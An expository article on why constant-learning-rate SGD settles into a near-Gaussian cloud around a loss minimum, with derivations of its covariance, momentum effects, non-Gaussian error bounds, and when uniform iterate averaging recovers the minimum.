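# Why SGD with a fixed learning rate samples near a Gaussian around a loss minimum, and when a uniform average of weights finds its centre

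## What is being claimed about SGD with a fixed learning rate?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits the weights of a machine-learning model to data by taking many small steps, each against the gradient of the loss (the measure of the model's error) on a random sample of the data. If the learning rate, which scales the steps, shrinks over time in the right way, the weights settle at a local minimum, a point where the loss is lowest in its neighbourhood. If the learning rate is fixed, the weights approach the minimum and then keep moving around it for as long as training runs. Two claims about this motion have influenced how people train neural networks. The first is that the positions form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud centred on the minimum, and the second is that a plain average of many positions recovers the minimum.

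### The loss, the minibatch and the step

Let θ stand for the model's weights, written as one vector: a small regression has a dozen entries, a large language model has billions. The training data consist of N examples, and example n contributes a loss ℓₙ(θ), which is high when a model with weights θ does badly on that example. The loss as a whole is the average

L(θ) = (1/N) [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)].

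The gradient of the loss, g(θ), is the vector of partial derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase. Computing it exactly takes a pass over all N examples. SGD instead picks a minibatch of S examples uniformly at random and averages their gradients to get an estimate, ĝ(θ). This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible minibatches equals g(θ). The estimate from any single minibatch differs from g(θ), and the difference is the gradient noise.

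A covariance matrix describes how large the noise is and in which directions it points. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how far pairs of coordinates vary together. For the gradients of single examples the matrix is

C(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ (∇ℓₙ(θ) − g(θ)) (∇ℓₙ(θ) − g(θ))ᵀ,

and a minibatch of S independent draws has noise covariance C/S. Four times as many examples per step therefore halve the typical size of the miss.

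One step of SGD is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ε ĝ(θ(t)),

where ε is the learning rate and the successive vectors θ(t) are the iterates. The notation follows Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, whose analysis is the usual reference for both claims.

The minimum, θ*, is the point where the loss is lowest in the region that training has reached. A complicated loss may have many such points, and θ* means the nearby one. Close to it, a smooth loss looks like a bowl:

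L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ A (θ − θ*).

Here A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. Its eigenvalues λ are the curvatures of the loss along its eigenvectors, so the loss rises faster in directions with larger λ. The excess loss of a point θ is L(θ) − L(θ*). L is the loss on the training data, so the model at θ* need not do best on new examples.

A toy problem with a single weight shows why SGD does not come to rest at θ*. Take two examples, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)². Their average is ½θ² + ½, so the minimum lies at θ* = 0 and the curvature is 1. Now run SGD with minibatches of one example. At θ = 0 the full gradient is zero, but the gradient of the sampled example is −1 or +1, and the next step pushes the weight a distance ε to the right or to the left. The same thing happens in real problems: at the minimum the gradients of the examples cancel on average,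 while individually they are usually not zero. (The exception is a model that fits every example so well that each single gradient vanishes at θ*. The noise then vanishes there too.)

### Falling and fixed learning rates

The classical solution is to shrink the steps. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) considered an experimenter who chooses a level x, observes a noisy response with unknown expected value M(x), and wants the level at which M(x) equals a target α. One application they had in mind was bioassay, where the experimenter looks for the dose at which a given fraction of subjects respond and sees only whether there was a response in each trial. At step n, their rule moves the level by aₙ times the difference between the target and the latest observation. If the response is a gradient and the target is zero, this rule is SGD for one weight with learning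 rate aₙ.

Robbins and Monro proved that the levels converge to the right answer if, besides some conditions on M and on the responses, the step sizes meet two requirements:

- the sum a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite, so that the procedure can travel any distance from a poor starting point;
- the sum of the squares a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + … is finite, which limits the total variance that noise can add.

The choice aₙ = 1/n satisfies both conditions, since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound while the sum of the squares is π²/6. A fixed learning rate satisfies only the first. Noise of about the same strength enters at every step, so the iterates do not converge to a single point.

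The iterates can still settle down in a weaker sense. Each one depends only on the previous iterate and a fresh random minibatch, so the sequence is a Markov chain, and a Markov chain can have a stationary distribution, which is a distribution of positions that another step leaves unchanged. The toy problem with ε = ½ has one that is easy to check by hand. Each step replaces θ by θ/2 + ½ or θ/2 − ½ with equal probability. If θ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, then θ/2 is uniformly distributed between −½ and ½, and the random shift moves it into the interval from 0 to 1 or the interval from −1 to 0. The new θ is again uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so the distribution stays the same even though the weight keeps moving.

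The stationary mean is the centre of mass of the stationary distribution, and the stationary covariance, Σ, measures how widely the iterates scatter around that mean. In the toy problem, the mean is 0 and the covariance is ⅓.

*Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2018) gives some practical reasons to keep the learning rate fixed, even though doing so gives up convergence. There is one number to choose instead of a whole schedule, and on well-behaved problems the influence of the starting point fades exponentially fast. They also remark that the remaining error is often tolerable in machine learning, where a prediction 0.1% away from the optimal one often does no harm. The two claims suggest a further advantage, which is that the leftover motion carries usable information about where the minimum is.

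### Two claims

The first claim is that each iterate is approximately a random draw from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean θ* and covariance Σ, once SGD has reached the neighbourhood of θ* and the influence of the starting point has faded. In many dimensions, this distribution is a cloud with elliptical contours, wider in some directions than in others. Mandt and colleagues use four assumptions about the noise, the size of the steps and the shape of the loss to derive this result and a formula relating Σ to the learning rate, the minibatch size, the Hessian and the gradient noise. The claim doesn't cover earlier training, when the weights are still moving towards the minimum.

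The second claim is about an average. Take the iterates over a window of T steps and give each the same weight:

uniform average = (1/T) [θ(1) + θ(2) + … + θ(T)].

The claim is that this average lies close to θ* and gets closer to it as the window grows, even though the individual iterates never get closer.

The second claim would follow from the first because the average of many draws from a distribution approaches its mean, which is θ* under the first claim. Consecutive iterates are only one small step apart, so they are not independent draws. This slows the average's convergence but does not prevent it, provided that each position's influence on later ones eventually fades.

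However, that argument depends on only one part of the first claim, the location of the mean. It doesn't require a Gaussian shape, and the formula for Σ matters only for how long the window has to be. In the toy problem with ε = ½, the stationary distribution is flat between −1 and 1, yet the uniform average still converges to the minimum at 0. (That learning rate is very large for the problem. With a small one, the distribution is close to a Gaussian.) So finding non-Gaussian iterates in some network would be evidence against the first claim but would have little effect on the second.

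The reverse case is more troublesome. Suppose the iterates follow a flawless Gaussian whose centre lies somewhere other than θ*. The uniform average then converges to that other point, and a longer window only pins down the wrong answer more precisely. Dieuleveut and colleagues make this explicit by splitting the error of the average in two:

average − minimum = (average − stationary mean) + (stationary mean − minimum).

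The first bracket is random and shrinks as the averaging window grows. The second is a fixed displacement that depends on the loss, the noise and the learning rate, and a longer window does not remove it.

The second bracket need not be zero. If a valley has a steep wall on one side and a gentle slope on the other, noise carries the iterates farther up the gentle side, and the weak gradient there brings them back slowly, so their mean ends up on that side of the lowest point. The displacement vanishes if the loss is exactly quadratic. Mandt and colleagues assume that the loss is close to quadratic wherever the iterates go, so in their analysis the stationary mean and the minimum are the same point. For any other loss, treating them as the same point requires showing that they coincide or that the gap between them is too small to matter.

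### Where the idea came from

Constant step sizes and averaging were both studied before deep learning, largely separately. Kushner and Huang (1979), in *Asymptotic Properties of Stochastic Approximations with Constant Coefficients*, studied Robbins–Monro-type procedures with a constant step size. Pflug (1986), in *Stochastic Minimization with Constant Step-Size*, examined the stationary distribution of such a procedure when it is used for minimization. Averaging is usually credited to a 1988 technical report by David Ruppert and to Polyak and Juditsky (1992), who proved in *Acceleration of stochastic approximation by averaging* that the averaged trajectory converges at the highest possible rate. As Kushner and Yang (1993) summarize it in *Stochastic approximation with averaging of the iterates*, their theorem assumes step sizes that go to zero more slowly than 1/n. People who cite it to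 support averaging at a fixed learning rate are therefore relying on a result for a related but different case.

The Gaussian picture reached machine learning through Mandt, Hoffman and Blei's *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) and their longer 2017 paper. They mainly wanted to approximate a Bayesian posterior with little computation, rather than to find the minimum. The posterior is the distribution that describes which weights remain plausible after seeing the data, and they proposed tuning SGD until its stationary distribution resembled it. The 2017 paper adds an analysis of iterate averaging. They note that averaging is usually combined with a slowly decreasing learning rate, which removes asymptotic bias, and that they analyse a simplified version with a constant rate.

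A year later, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) put the result to a different use in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. They used it to partly justify stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which takes a uniform average of checkpoints, copies of the weights saved while the learning rate is held high or cycled. If the iterates are draws from a Gaussian in d dimensions, and d is large, then nearly all of them lie close to the surface of an ellipsoid, about √d from its centre after each direction is divided by its standard deviation. SGD at a fixed rate would then stay near this surface and almost never reach the best point at the centre, while the average of its iterates would move inside the ellipsoid.

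In this argument, the ellipsoid comes from the Gaussian. The conclusion that the average converges to the minimum again depends only on where the Gaussian is centred. Izmailov and colleagues take that location from Mandt and colleagues, and describe the simplifying assumptions behind it as strong. They also cite Polyak and Juditsky, but concede that the proof needs a convex loss, one with a single basin and no bumps, and that a neural network's loss is not convex. They respond that the loss surface is approximately convex along the path SGD takes.

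## Why do the iterates settle into a nearly Gaussian distribution, and what sets its width?

Izmailov and colleagues relied on a Gaussian from a calculation by Mandt and colleagues, which balances two effects near the minimum. The slope of the loss pulls the weights back towards θ*, while the gradient noise pushes them in random directions. The pull gets stronger with distance from θ* but the noise does not, so the distribution stops widening when the pull removes as much spread at each step as the noise adds.

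### One weight

A loss with a single weight is enough to work out that width. Let the curvature be λ, so that the gradient at θ is λ(θ − θ*), and let the gradients of single examples vary around it with variance c, the same at every θ. A minibatch of S examples then has noise variance c/S. If x stands for the displacement θ − θ*, one step of SGD is

x(t+1) = (1 − ελ) x(t) − ε × noise.

The step multiplies the old displacement by 1 − ελ and adds a fresh random push with variance ε²c/S. Since the push is independent of the old displacement, the variances add:

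new variance = (1 − ελ)² × old variance + ε²c/S.

Under the stationary distribution the new variance equals the old one, and solving for it gives

variance = εc / (Sλ(2 − ελ)).

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives this result and its counterpart for many weights directly from the update rule. The noise needs a finite variance but doesn't have to be Gaussian. In the toy problem with two examples, λ, c and S are all 1, so with ε = ½ the formula gives ⅓, which matches the variance of a uniform distribution between −1 and 1.

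The formula applies only when ελ is below 2. When ελ is below 1, a step without noise takes the weight part of the way back to the minimum. Between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots and lands on the other side, but closer than before. Above 2, each step lands it farther away than it started, so the iterates diverge. For small ελ, the term 2 − ελ is nearly 2, so the variance is close to εc/(2Sλ).

The shape of the distribution follows from writing out where a displacement comes from. Once the starting point no longer matters,

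x(t+1) = −ε [noise(t) + (1 − ελ) noise(t−1) + (1 − ελ)² noise(t−2) + …].

The current position is a weighted sum of all past noise, with weights that shrink by a factor of 1 − ελ at each step. If ελ is small, the weights shrink slowly, so many terms contribute and none dominates. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian even if the individual contributions are not. In the toy problem with ε = ½, the latest push alone supplies three quarters of the variance, which is why the distribution is flat instead of bell-shaped. With ε = 0.01, the latest push supplies about 2% of the variance.

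Seo (2026), in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*, gives a similar quick estimate of the width. Only about the last 1/ε steps contribute noticeably, and each adds noise of size ε. Because the contributions are independent, their sum grows as the square root of their number, so the total is about √(1/ε) × ε = √ε.

### Many weights and four assumptions

With many weights, the matrices A and C take the place of λ and c. Mandt and colleagues make four assumptions to get a complete description:

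1. The gradient noise is Gaussian. A minibatch gradient is an average over S independently drawn examples, so the central limit theorem suggests a Gaussian with covariance C/S.
2. The noise covariance C(θ) is the same matrix C wherever the iterates go. This is plausible if they stay in a small region.
3. The steps are small enough that a process in continuous time can stand in for the sequence of jumps.
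4. The iterates stay where the loss is quadratic, with a positive definite Hessian A, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

Mandt and colleagues support the quadratic assumption by noting that the time a noisy process needs to leave a basin typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier, so the iterates can stay near one deep minimum for a very long time.

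Gaussian noise with a constant covariance turns the SGD step into

θ(t+1) − θ(t) = −ε g(θ(t)) + (ε/√S) B ΔW.

Here ΔW is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and B is a matrix with BBᵀ = C, which stretches and rotates that vector until it has the right covariance. (The sign of the noise is irrelevant because a centred Gaussian is symmetric.) Passing to continuous time and inserting the gradient of a quadratic loss, A(θ − θ*), gives

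dθ = −εA(θ − θ*) dt + (ε/√S) B dW.

Time t still counts SGD steps, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The equation describes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a continuous random motion pulled back to a centre in proportion to its distance from it. Its stationary distribution is exactly Gaussian, with mean θ* and a covariance Σ that solves

AΣ + ΣA = (ε/S) C.

This covariance equation describes the balance between pull and noise. Over a short time dt, the pull reduces the covariance by ε(AΣ + ΣA) dt, and the noise increases it by (ε²/S)C dt. At stationarity these amounts are equal, and dividing both by ε dt gives the equation. The Hessian A appears on both sides of Σ because a covariance is an average product of two displacements, and the pull acts on both.

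In coordinates along the eigenvectors of A, the solution can be read off entry by entry:

Σᵢⱼ = (ε/S) Cᵢⱼ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

The diagonal entries are εCᵢᵢ/(2Sλᵢ), the small-step variance for one weight. Off the diagonal, correlated noise in two directions produces correlated displacements, so the cloud's long axis need not run along the flattest direction of the loss.

The ratio of the learning rate to the minibatch size, ε/S, sets the overall size of the cloud. The pull towards the minimum removes covariance in proportion to ε, while the noise adds it in proportion to ε², so the variance is proportional to ε. A larger minibatch reduces only the noise. Doubling both the learning rate and the minibatch size therefore leaves the cloud unchanged, as long as the steps stay small. Quadrupling the learning rate alone makes the cloud twice as wide.

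### When the noise matches the curvature

If C = A, the covariance equation has the solution Σ = (ε/2S)I, where I is the identity matrix. In steeper directions, the pull toward the minimum is stronger, but the noise variance is larger in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. The iterates therefore spread equally in all directions, even when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

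Mandt and colleagues obtain C = A by also assuming that the loss is a negative log-probability and that a large data set came from the model SGD is fitting. The covariance of the single-example gradients is then the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights, and it equals the Hessian. Liu and colleagues use a similar approximation for minibatch noise and call it "somewhat crude". Even when C = A, the cloud is not perfectly round at a finite learning rate. Liu and colleagues' discrete-time formula gives a variance of ε/(S(2 − ελ)), which is slightly larger in steep directions.

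### Momentum

Many people train with momentum, which lets each gradient go on moving the weights after the step in which SGD computed it. In the version that Mandt and colleagues analyse, a velocity u changes according to

u(t+1) = (1 − μ) u(t) − ε ĝ(θ(t)),

and the weights then move by u(t+1). The damping μ lies between 0 and 1, and μ = 1 is plain SGD. A single gradient moves the weights by ε times its size at once, then by ε(1 − μ), then by ε(1 − μ)², and so on, which adds up to ε/μ. So over many steps momentum acts much like a learning rate of ε/μ, and the covariance equation changes accordingly:

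AΣ + ΣA = (ε/(μS)) C.

Momentum changes the size of the cloud but not its shape. With μ = 0.1 (a momentum coefficient of 0.9 in the more common notation), the variance is ten times that of plain SGD at the same ε. In discrete time, Liu and colleagues' formula for one weight becomes εc/(μSλ(2 − ελ/(2 − μ))), so momentum also raises the stability limit for ελ from 2 to 2(2 − μ).

### How much of this depends on the assumptions?

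For a quadratic loss, the covariance depends on very little. Liu and colleagues show that the exact equation for SGD in discrete steps is

AΣ + ΣA − εAΣA = (ε/S) C.

The extra term comes from squaring 1 − ελ. Leaving it out multiplies the predicted variance in a direction by 1 − ελ/2, making it 5% too small at ελ = 0.1 and 50% too small at ελ = 1. The continuous-time equation is thus a first-order approximation, accurate for small ε.

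The noise covariance doesn't have to be constant either. It is constant when estimating a mean with squared loss, for example, because each example's gradient differs from the full gradient by the same amount at every θ. In linear regression it is a quadratic function of the weights, as Mandt and colleagues point out. But Dieuleveut and colleagues proved that the exact equation still holds for a quadratic loss if C is replaced by the average of C(θ) over the stationary distribution. The balance that sets the covariance therefore holds without Gaussian noise, constant noise or continuous time, though these assumptions are needed for an exactly Gaussian shape and for a formula that can be evaluated at θ*.

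### Two directions with very different curvature

A small example shows how much the widths can differ within one model. The loss is quadratic in two weights, one along a steep direction (λ = 1) and one along a flat direction (λ = 0.01). The noise is independent in the two directions, with variance c = 1 in each. The learning rate is ε = 0.1 and the minibatch size is S = 10.

| | Steep direction, λ = 1 | Flat direction, λ = 0.01 |
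|---|---|---|
| Variance of the iterates | 0.00526 | 0.500 |
| Standard deviation | 0.073 | 0.707 |
| Average excess loss | 0.0026 | 0.0025 |
| Steps until half of a starting displacement is gone | about 7 | about 693 |

The variances differ by a factor of 95, yet the excess losses are nearly equal. In the flat direction the weight strays about ten times as far, but straying there costs a hundredth as much per unit of squared distance. In the formula, the average excess loss is ½λ times the variance, or

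εc / (2S(2 − ελ)),

and λ has dropped out except in the small correction. For small steps each direction contributes about εc/(4S), and a loss with many directions has a total excess of about (ε/4S) tr(C), where tr(C), the trace, is the sum of the noise variances. The contributions add up: a thousand directions like these would cost about 2.5.

Distance from the minimum and excess loss are therefore very different measures of SGD's error. Here the flat direction accounts for 99% of the average squared distance but slightly less than half of the excess loss. Successive positions also stay correlated a hundred times longer along the flat direction than along the steep one, which determines how long an averaging window has to be.

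### Testing the predicted covariance

Mandt and colleagues compared the covariance equation with actual SGD runs on three data sets.

| Data set | Model | Examples | Features | Minibatch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | Linear regression | 4,898 | 11 | 100 |
| Protein structure | Linear regression | 45,730 | 8 | 100 |
| Skin segmentation | Logistic regression | 245,057 | 3 | 10,000 |

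They rescaled the features to unit length, added a quadratic penalty on the weights, and set the learning rate with a formula meant to bring the stationary distribution close to the Bayesian posterior. Then they plotted the measured and predicted covariance of the iterates as ellipses, in the two directions where the posterior was narrowest and widest. For wine they also compared the full 11-by-11 matrices. They report "very good agreement" but do not quantify the error in the covariance. Wine, the smallest data set, needed the largest learning rate, and the finite steps there kept a variant of SGD with rescaled steps from quite reaching the distribution they had tuned it to produce.

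This is good evidence for the equation under conditions that favour it. Two of the three problems were linear regressions, whose loss is exactly quadratic, so they could not test the assumption of a quadratic loss. The minibatches were large enough for nearly Gaussian noise, and the models had about a dozen weights at most. But Liu and colleagues cite the same plots as an example of continuous-time predictions that deviate from experiment. They report that their own discrete-time formula agrees much better with simulations at large learning rates.

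### Convergence to a stationary distribution

The calculations so far assume that the iterates reach a stationary distribution. Dieuleveut and colleagues proved that they do, even when the loss is not quadratic, under certain conditions. The main one is strong convexity, meaning that the curvature of L is at least some m > 0 in every direction at every point. The loss on each random sample must also be convex, with curvature at most M, and the learning rate must be below 2/M. This limit can be stricter than keeping ελ below 2, since the loss on a single example may be much more sharply curved than the average loss. The noise may have any distribution with finite variance, and that distribution may change with θ.

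The proof uses a coupling. Run two copies of SGD from different starting points, and give both copies the same minibatch at every step. Let d be the vector from one copy to the other, Δg the difference between their full gradients, and Δĝ the difference between their minibatch gradients. After one step, the average squared distance between them is

E‖d‖² − 2ε E⟨Δg, d⟩ + ε² E‖Δĝ‖²,

where E denotes an average over the randomness and ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product. The middle term pulls the copies together. The last term could push them apart, but convexity and the bound M keep it below ε²M E⟨Δg, d⟩. Strong convexity makes ⟨Δg, d⟩ at least m‖d‖². Together, these inequalities show that each step multiplies the average squared distance by at most

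1 − 2εm(1 − εM/2).

This number is below 1, so the distance shrinks geometrically. In the toy problem with ε = ½, the distance between the two copies halves at each step, whichever example SGD draws.

If the second copy is the first with a one-step head start, the coupling shows that the distributions after t and t + 1 steps get closer geometrically as t grows, so the distributions converge to a limit. The limit doesn't depend on the starting point, because the coupling also brings together runs that start at different points. Convergence can still be slow. With ε = 0.1, m = 0.01 and M = 1, the factor for the squared distance is 0.9981 per step, and reducing the distance between two copies a thousandfold may take about 7,300 steps.

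### The Gaussian limit for small steps

Strong convexity gives a unique stationary distribution, but that distribution need not be Gaussian at a given learning rate. Pflug proved in 1986 that, under suitable conditions, the distribution of (θ − θ*)/√ε tends to a Gaussian as the learning rate ε goes to 0. Without the division by √ε, the distribution would collapse to a point. The covariance Σ₀ of the limiting Gaussian solves AΣ₀ + Σ₀A = C/S, with C taken at θ*. This is the equation of Mandt and colleagues with ε divided out.

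If the steps are small, most of the four assumptions don't need to be made separately. As ε falls, the iterates stay within a smaller region, where the noise covariance varies less and the loss is closer to its quadratic approximation. The jumps also become closer to continuous motion. The gradient noise doesn't need to be Gaussian either, because the central limit theorem can act over many successive steps instead of over the examples in one minibatch. This holds even when each minibatch is one example with only two possible gradients, as in the toy problem.

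The Gaussian approximation also requires positive curvature at the minimum, which reducing ε cannot provide. For a loss like θ⁴/4, whose curvature at the minimum is zero, the pull towards the minimum is so weak nearby that the distribution's width scales as the fourth root of ε instead of the square root. In *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study convex losses that are not strongly convex and find a non-Gaussian limit. This part of their analysis depends on unproved hypotheses, which they support with simulations.

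### How far from Gaussian at a fixed learning rate?

A limit doesn't show how accurate the Gaussian approximation is at the learning rate actually in use, but since 2025 several groups have bounded the error. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Approximation and Concentration of Constant Learning-Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a central limit theorem for the iterates that holds from any starting point. They also proved what they describe as the first Berry–Esseen bound for a constant learning rate, which explicitly bounds the error of the Gaussian approximation. Haque, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Accurately Can a Gaussian Approximate Stochastic Approximation Iterates?*, found a bound with two parts. One decays exponentially with the number of steps, as the influence of the starting point fades, and the other is of order √ε, up to logarithmic factors.

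Both Wang and colleagues and Seo bound the distance between the stationary distribution itself and its Gaussian limit. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Wang and colleagues show that the stationary distribution, after division by √ε, is within a constant times √ε log(1/ε) of the limit. Their result holds for strongly convex losses with bounded third derivatives and noise of any shape with a finite third moment. Seo removed the logarithm under somewhat different conditions, including bounded noise.

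In the original units, Seo's bound on the error is a constant times ε, while the cloud's width is of order √ε. The error relative to the width is therefore at most of order √ε, so cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves the bound on this relative error. The constant depends on the number of weights, the curvatures and the noise, so we can't tell from the √ε scaling alone whether ε = 0.1 is small enough for a given model.

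The √ε order of the error cannot be improved in general. In an example by Wang and colleagues, the loss is slightly asymmetric and the stationary mean moves off the minimum. Seo found an error of the same order even for a quadratic loss, with noise that is symmetric and uncorrelated from step to step but not independent. In that case, the sine of the scaled displacement averages about 0.2√ε, whereas any Gaussian centred on the minimum would give zero.

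Wang and colleagues and Seo assume that the noise does not depend on the weights, but minibatch noise usually does. Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, allow for that dependence, again with a strongly convex loss. They also show that, once SGD has run long enough that its starting point no longer matters, one can construct an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process that stays close to the scaled iterates for about T/ε steps, for any fixed T. The largest gap over those steps goes to zero in probability as ε shrinks, and the process has exactly the covariance that Mandt and colleagues predict. For these losses, this proves the continuous-time approximation for entire paths, where previously it was only assumed.

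### Several minima, and a small neural network

A neural network's loss is not convex and can have many minima. *Moment-Accurate Gaussian Mixtures for Constant-Step Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wu, 2026) extends the analysis to losses with finitely many minima and saddle points, none of them flat in any direction. For small ε, the stationary distribution is then close to a mixture of Gaussians. If the noise can push the weights off every saddle point, nearly all of the probability is around the minima, and the covariance around each minimum solves the same equation as before, with that minimum's A and C. The share of time that SGD spends near each minimum depends on the whole loss landscape.

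Their theorem also covers variances and average losses, which convergence to a Gaussian shape does not guarantee. Suppose a process looks like a standard Gaussian except that, with probability 1/R², it sits at distance R from the centre. For large R, almost every observation looks Gaussian, but the rare excursions double the average squared distance from about 1 to about 2. Li and Wu rule out such contributions and recover the average excess loss (ε/4S) tr(C) around each minimum.

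Li and Wu then tested the predictions on a network with four hidden units and 64 trainable weights that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. They added a penalty on the weights and some artificial noise to satisfy the theorem's conditions. At the smallest learning rate, where ε times the largest curvature was 0.000625, SGD with minibatches of one example had an average excess loss 2.9% above the prediction, and the variance of the network's outputs was on average 1.4% below its prediction. Accurate predictions required the full noise covariance. With it, individual output variances differed from their predicted values by 6 to 7% on average, and much of that error came from the finite length of the runs. The error rose to around 230% when they ignored the correlations in the noise and to nearly 190% when they treated the noise as equal in all directions.

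When the learning rate was eight times as large, the predictions no longer matched the results. With minibatches of one example, the output variances exceeded the predictions by 47% and the excess loss by 89%. The product of learning rate and largest curvature was only 0.005, far below the stability limit of 2, and the discrete-time correction for a quadratic loss accounts for at most 0.25% of extra loss. The remaining explanation is that curvature and noise change across the wider cloud. A learning rate far below the stability limit can therefore still be too large for the Gaussian formula to be accurate.

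## How much error does a uniform average of the iterates remove?

If the iterates were independent draws from a stationary distribution with covariance Σ, a uniform average of T of them would have covariance Σ/T. Successive iterates are strongly correlated, so averaging them removes less error. The shortfall is modest along steep directions of the loss but can be very large along flat ones. For a quadratic loss, the stationary mean is the minimum, so once SGD has reached its stationary distribution, the average's only error is its random scatter around the minimum.

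### The variance of the average

With one weight, each step multiplies the displacement from θ* by ρ = 1 − ελ and adds fresh noise. Two positions k steps apart therefore have correlation ρᵏ. Let v be the stationary variance. Squaring the average produces a product for every pair of iterates in the window, and collecting the pairs by their distance gives

variance of average = (v/T) [1 + 2(1 − 1/T)ρ + 2(1 − 2/T)ρ² + … + (2/T)ρ^(T−1)].

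If the window is much longer than 1/(ελ) steps, the factors 1 − k/T are close to 1 for every k at which ρᵏ still matters. The bracket is then nearly a geometric series with sum (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so

variance of average ≈ (v/T) × (2 − ελ)/(ελ).

It takes (2 − ελ)/(ελ) successive iterates to reduce the variance as much as one independent draw would. Inserting the stationary variance v = εc/(Sλ(2 − ελ)) leaves

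variance of average ≈ c/(TSλ²),

which no longer contains the learning rate.

The calculation with many weights is the same. The covariance between positions k steps apart is (I − εA)ᵏΣ, and summing over all distances in both directions gives

(1/ε) A⁻¹ [AΣ + ΣA − εAΣA] A⁻¹.

By the exact covariance equation for SGD in discrete steps, the bracket equals (ε/S)C. Dividing by T gives

covariance of average ≈ A⁻¹CA⁻¹/(TS).

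Mandt and colleagues derive the same formula in continuous time. They point out that TS is the total number of examples processed. So in the long run, averaging over 1,000 steps with minibatches of ten locates the minimum as precisely as averaging over 10,000 steps with single examples.

### Why the learning rate drops out

A decomposition that Dieuleveut and colleagues discuss explains the cancellation without any autocorrelations. Add up the T updates of the window. The left side is the total movement, θ(T+1) − θ(1), and the right side is −ε times the sum of all gradients and all noise. Since the gradient of a quadratic loss is A(θ − θ*), solving for the average position gives

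average − θ* = −A⁻¹ × (average noise) + A⁻¹ (θ(1) − θ(T+1)) / (εT).

Over a long window, the weights end up close to where they began, relative to the total length of their path. The average pull towards the minimum must therefore cancel the average noise. The learning rate multiplies both the pull and the noise, so it doesn't affect where they balance. The learning rate appears only in the last term, which depends on the two ends of the window and shrinks as 1/T, while the noise term shrinks as 1/√T. The average of T independent minibatch noises has covariance C/(TS), and multiplying by A⁻¹ on both sides gives the formula above.

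The same argument covers a preconditioner, a fixed matrix H that multiplies every gradient, for example to enlarge the steps along flat directions. H multiplies both the pull and the noise, so it cancels when we solve for the average. Mandt and colleagues show this for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, where H changes the stationary covariance and the autocorrelation in ways that offset each other. Even the ideal preconditioner of Newton's method, H = A⁻¹, does not change the limiting covariance of the average.

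The cancellation is incomplete if the noise depends on the weights. Mou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *On Linear Stochastic Approximation*, proved a central limit theorem for the average at a fixed learning rate in linear problems, including linear regression. The limiting covariance is the classical A⁻¹CA⁻¹, with C taken at θ*, plus a correction proportional to ε when ε is small. The correction arises because the iterates stay some distance from θ*, where the noise is stronger.

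In regression with a single standard normal input and one example per step, the noise variance at displacement x is σ² + 2x², where σ² is the variance of the residuals. Averaging this noise variance over the stationary distribution shows that the variance of the averaged iterates is (2 − ε)/(2 − 3ε) times the classical value, which is 12% higher at a learning rate of ε = 0.1 and 1% higher at ε = 0.01. A smaller learning rate reduces this excess but makes the effect of the starting point fade more slowly. Mou and colleagues find that shrinking ε as T^(−1/3) balances the two effects in their error bound.

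### What Polyak and Juditsky proved

Polyak and Juditsky proved that the averaged trajectory asymptotically attains the covariance A⁻¹CA⁻¹/(TS). This is the best possible covariance for methods that learn about the loss only through noisy gradients, even if they also use second derivatives. Mou and colleagues call this kind of optimality local asymptotic minimaxity. Roughly, it means that no estimator has a smaller worst-case error over all problems very close to the one at hand, once the number of examples is large.

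*Lectures on optimization* (2026) illustrates the theorem with a problem that doesn't need SGD, estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known covariance A⁻¹. In this problem, A is both the Hessian of the loss and the noise covariance, so the averaged iterates have a limiting covariance of A⁻¹A A⁻¹ = A⁻¹, divided by the number of samples, which is also the covariance of the sample mean. More generally, if the model is correct, so that C = A, the average attains the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that an unbiased estimator can have. Averaging therefore recovers the covariance of the maximum-likelihood estimate "without inverting a Hessian at each iteration" (*Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, 2026).

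The same precision is harder to get from the last iterate. *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the last iterate converges fastest with a learning rate of the form b/t, but the constant b needs careful tuning. The best value in a direction with curvature λ is 1/λ, so with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, no single b suits both directions. Choosing b = 100 suits the flat direction but gives the steep one about 50 times the optimal variance. Choosing b = 1 suits the steep direction, but a starting displacement in the flat one then shrinks only as t^(−0.01), so halving it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many steps. Setting a separate rate for each direction requires the Hessian, while averaging achieves that precision in both directions without it.

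The theorem has conditions that matter for neural networks:

- **Learning rate.** For a quadratic loss, Polyak and Juditsky allow a fixed rate as long as ελ stays between 0 and 2 in every direction. Their condition that the rate must fall to zero applies to other losses.
- **Information.** Mandt and colleagues note that methods with more knowledge about the source of the noise can sometimes do better. SVRG and SAGA, two of their examples, exploit the fact that a training set is finite. Optimality is thus most meaningful when every example is new. With repeated passes over the same data, the minimum of the training loss is something one could in principle compute exactly.
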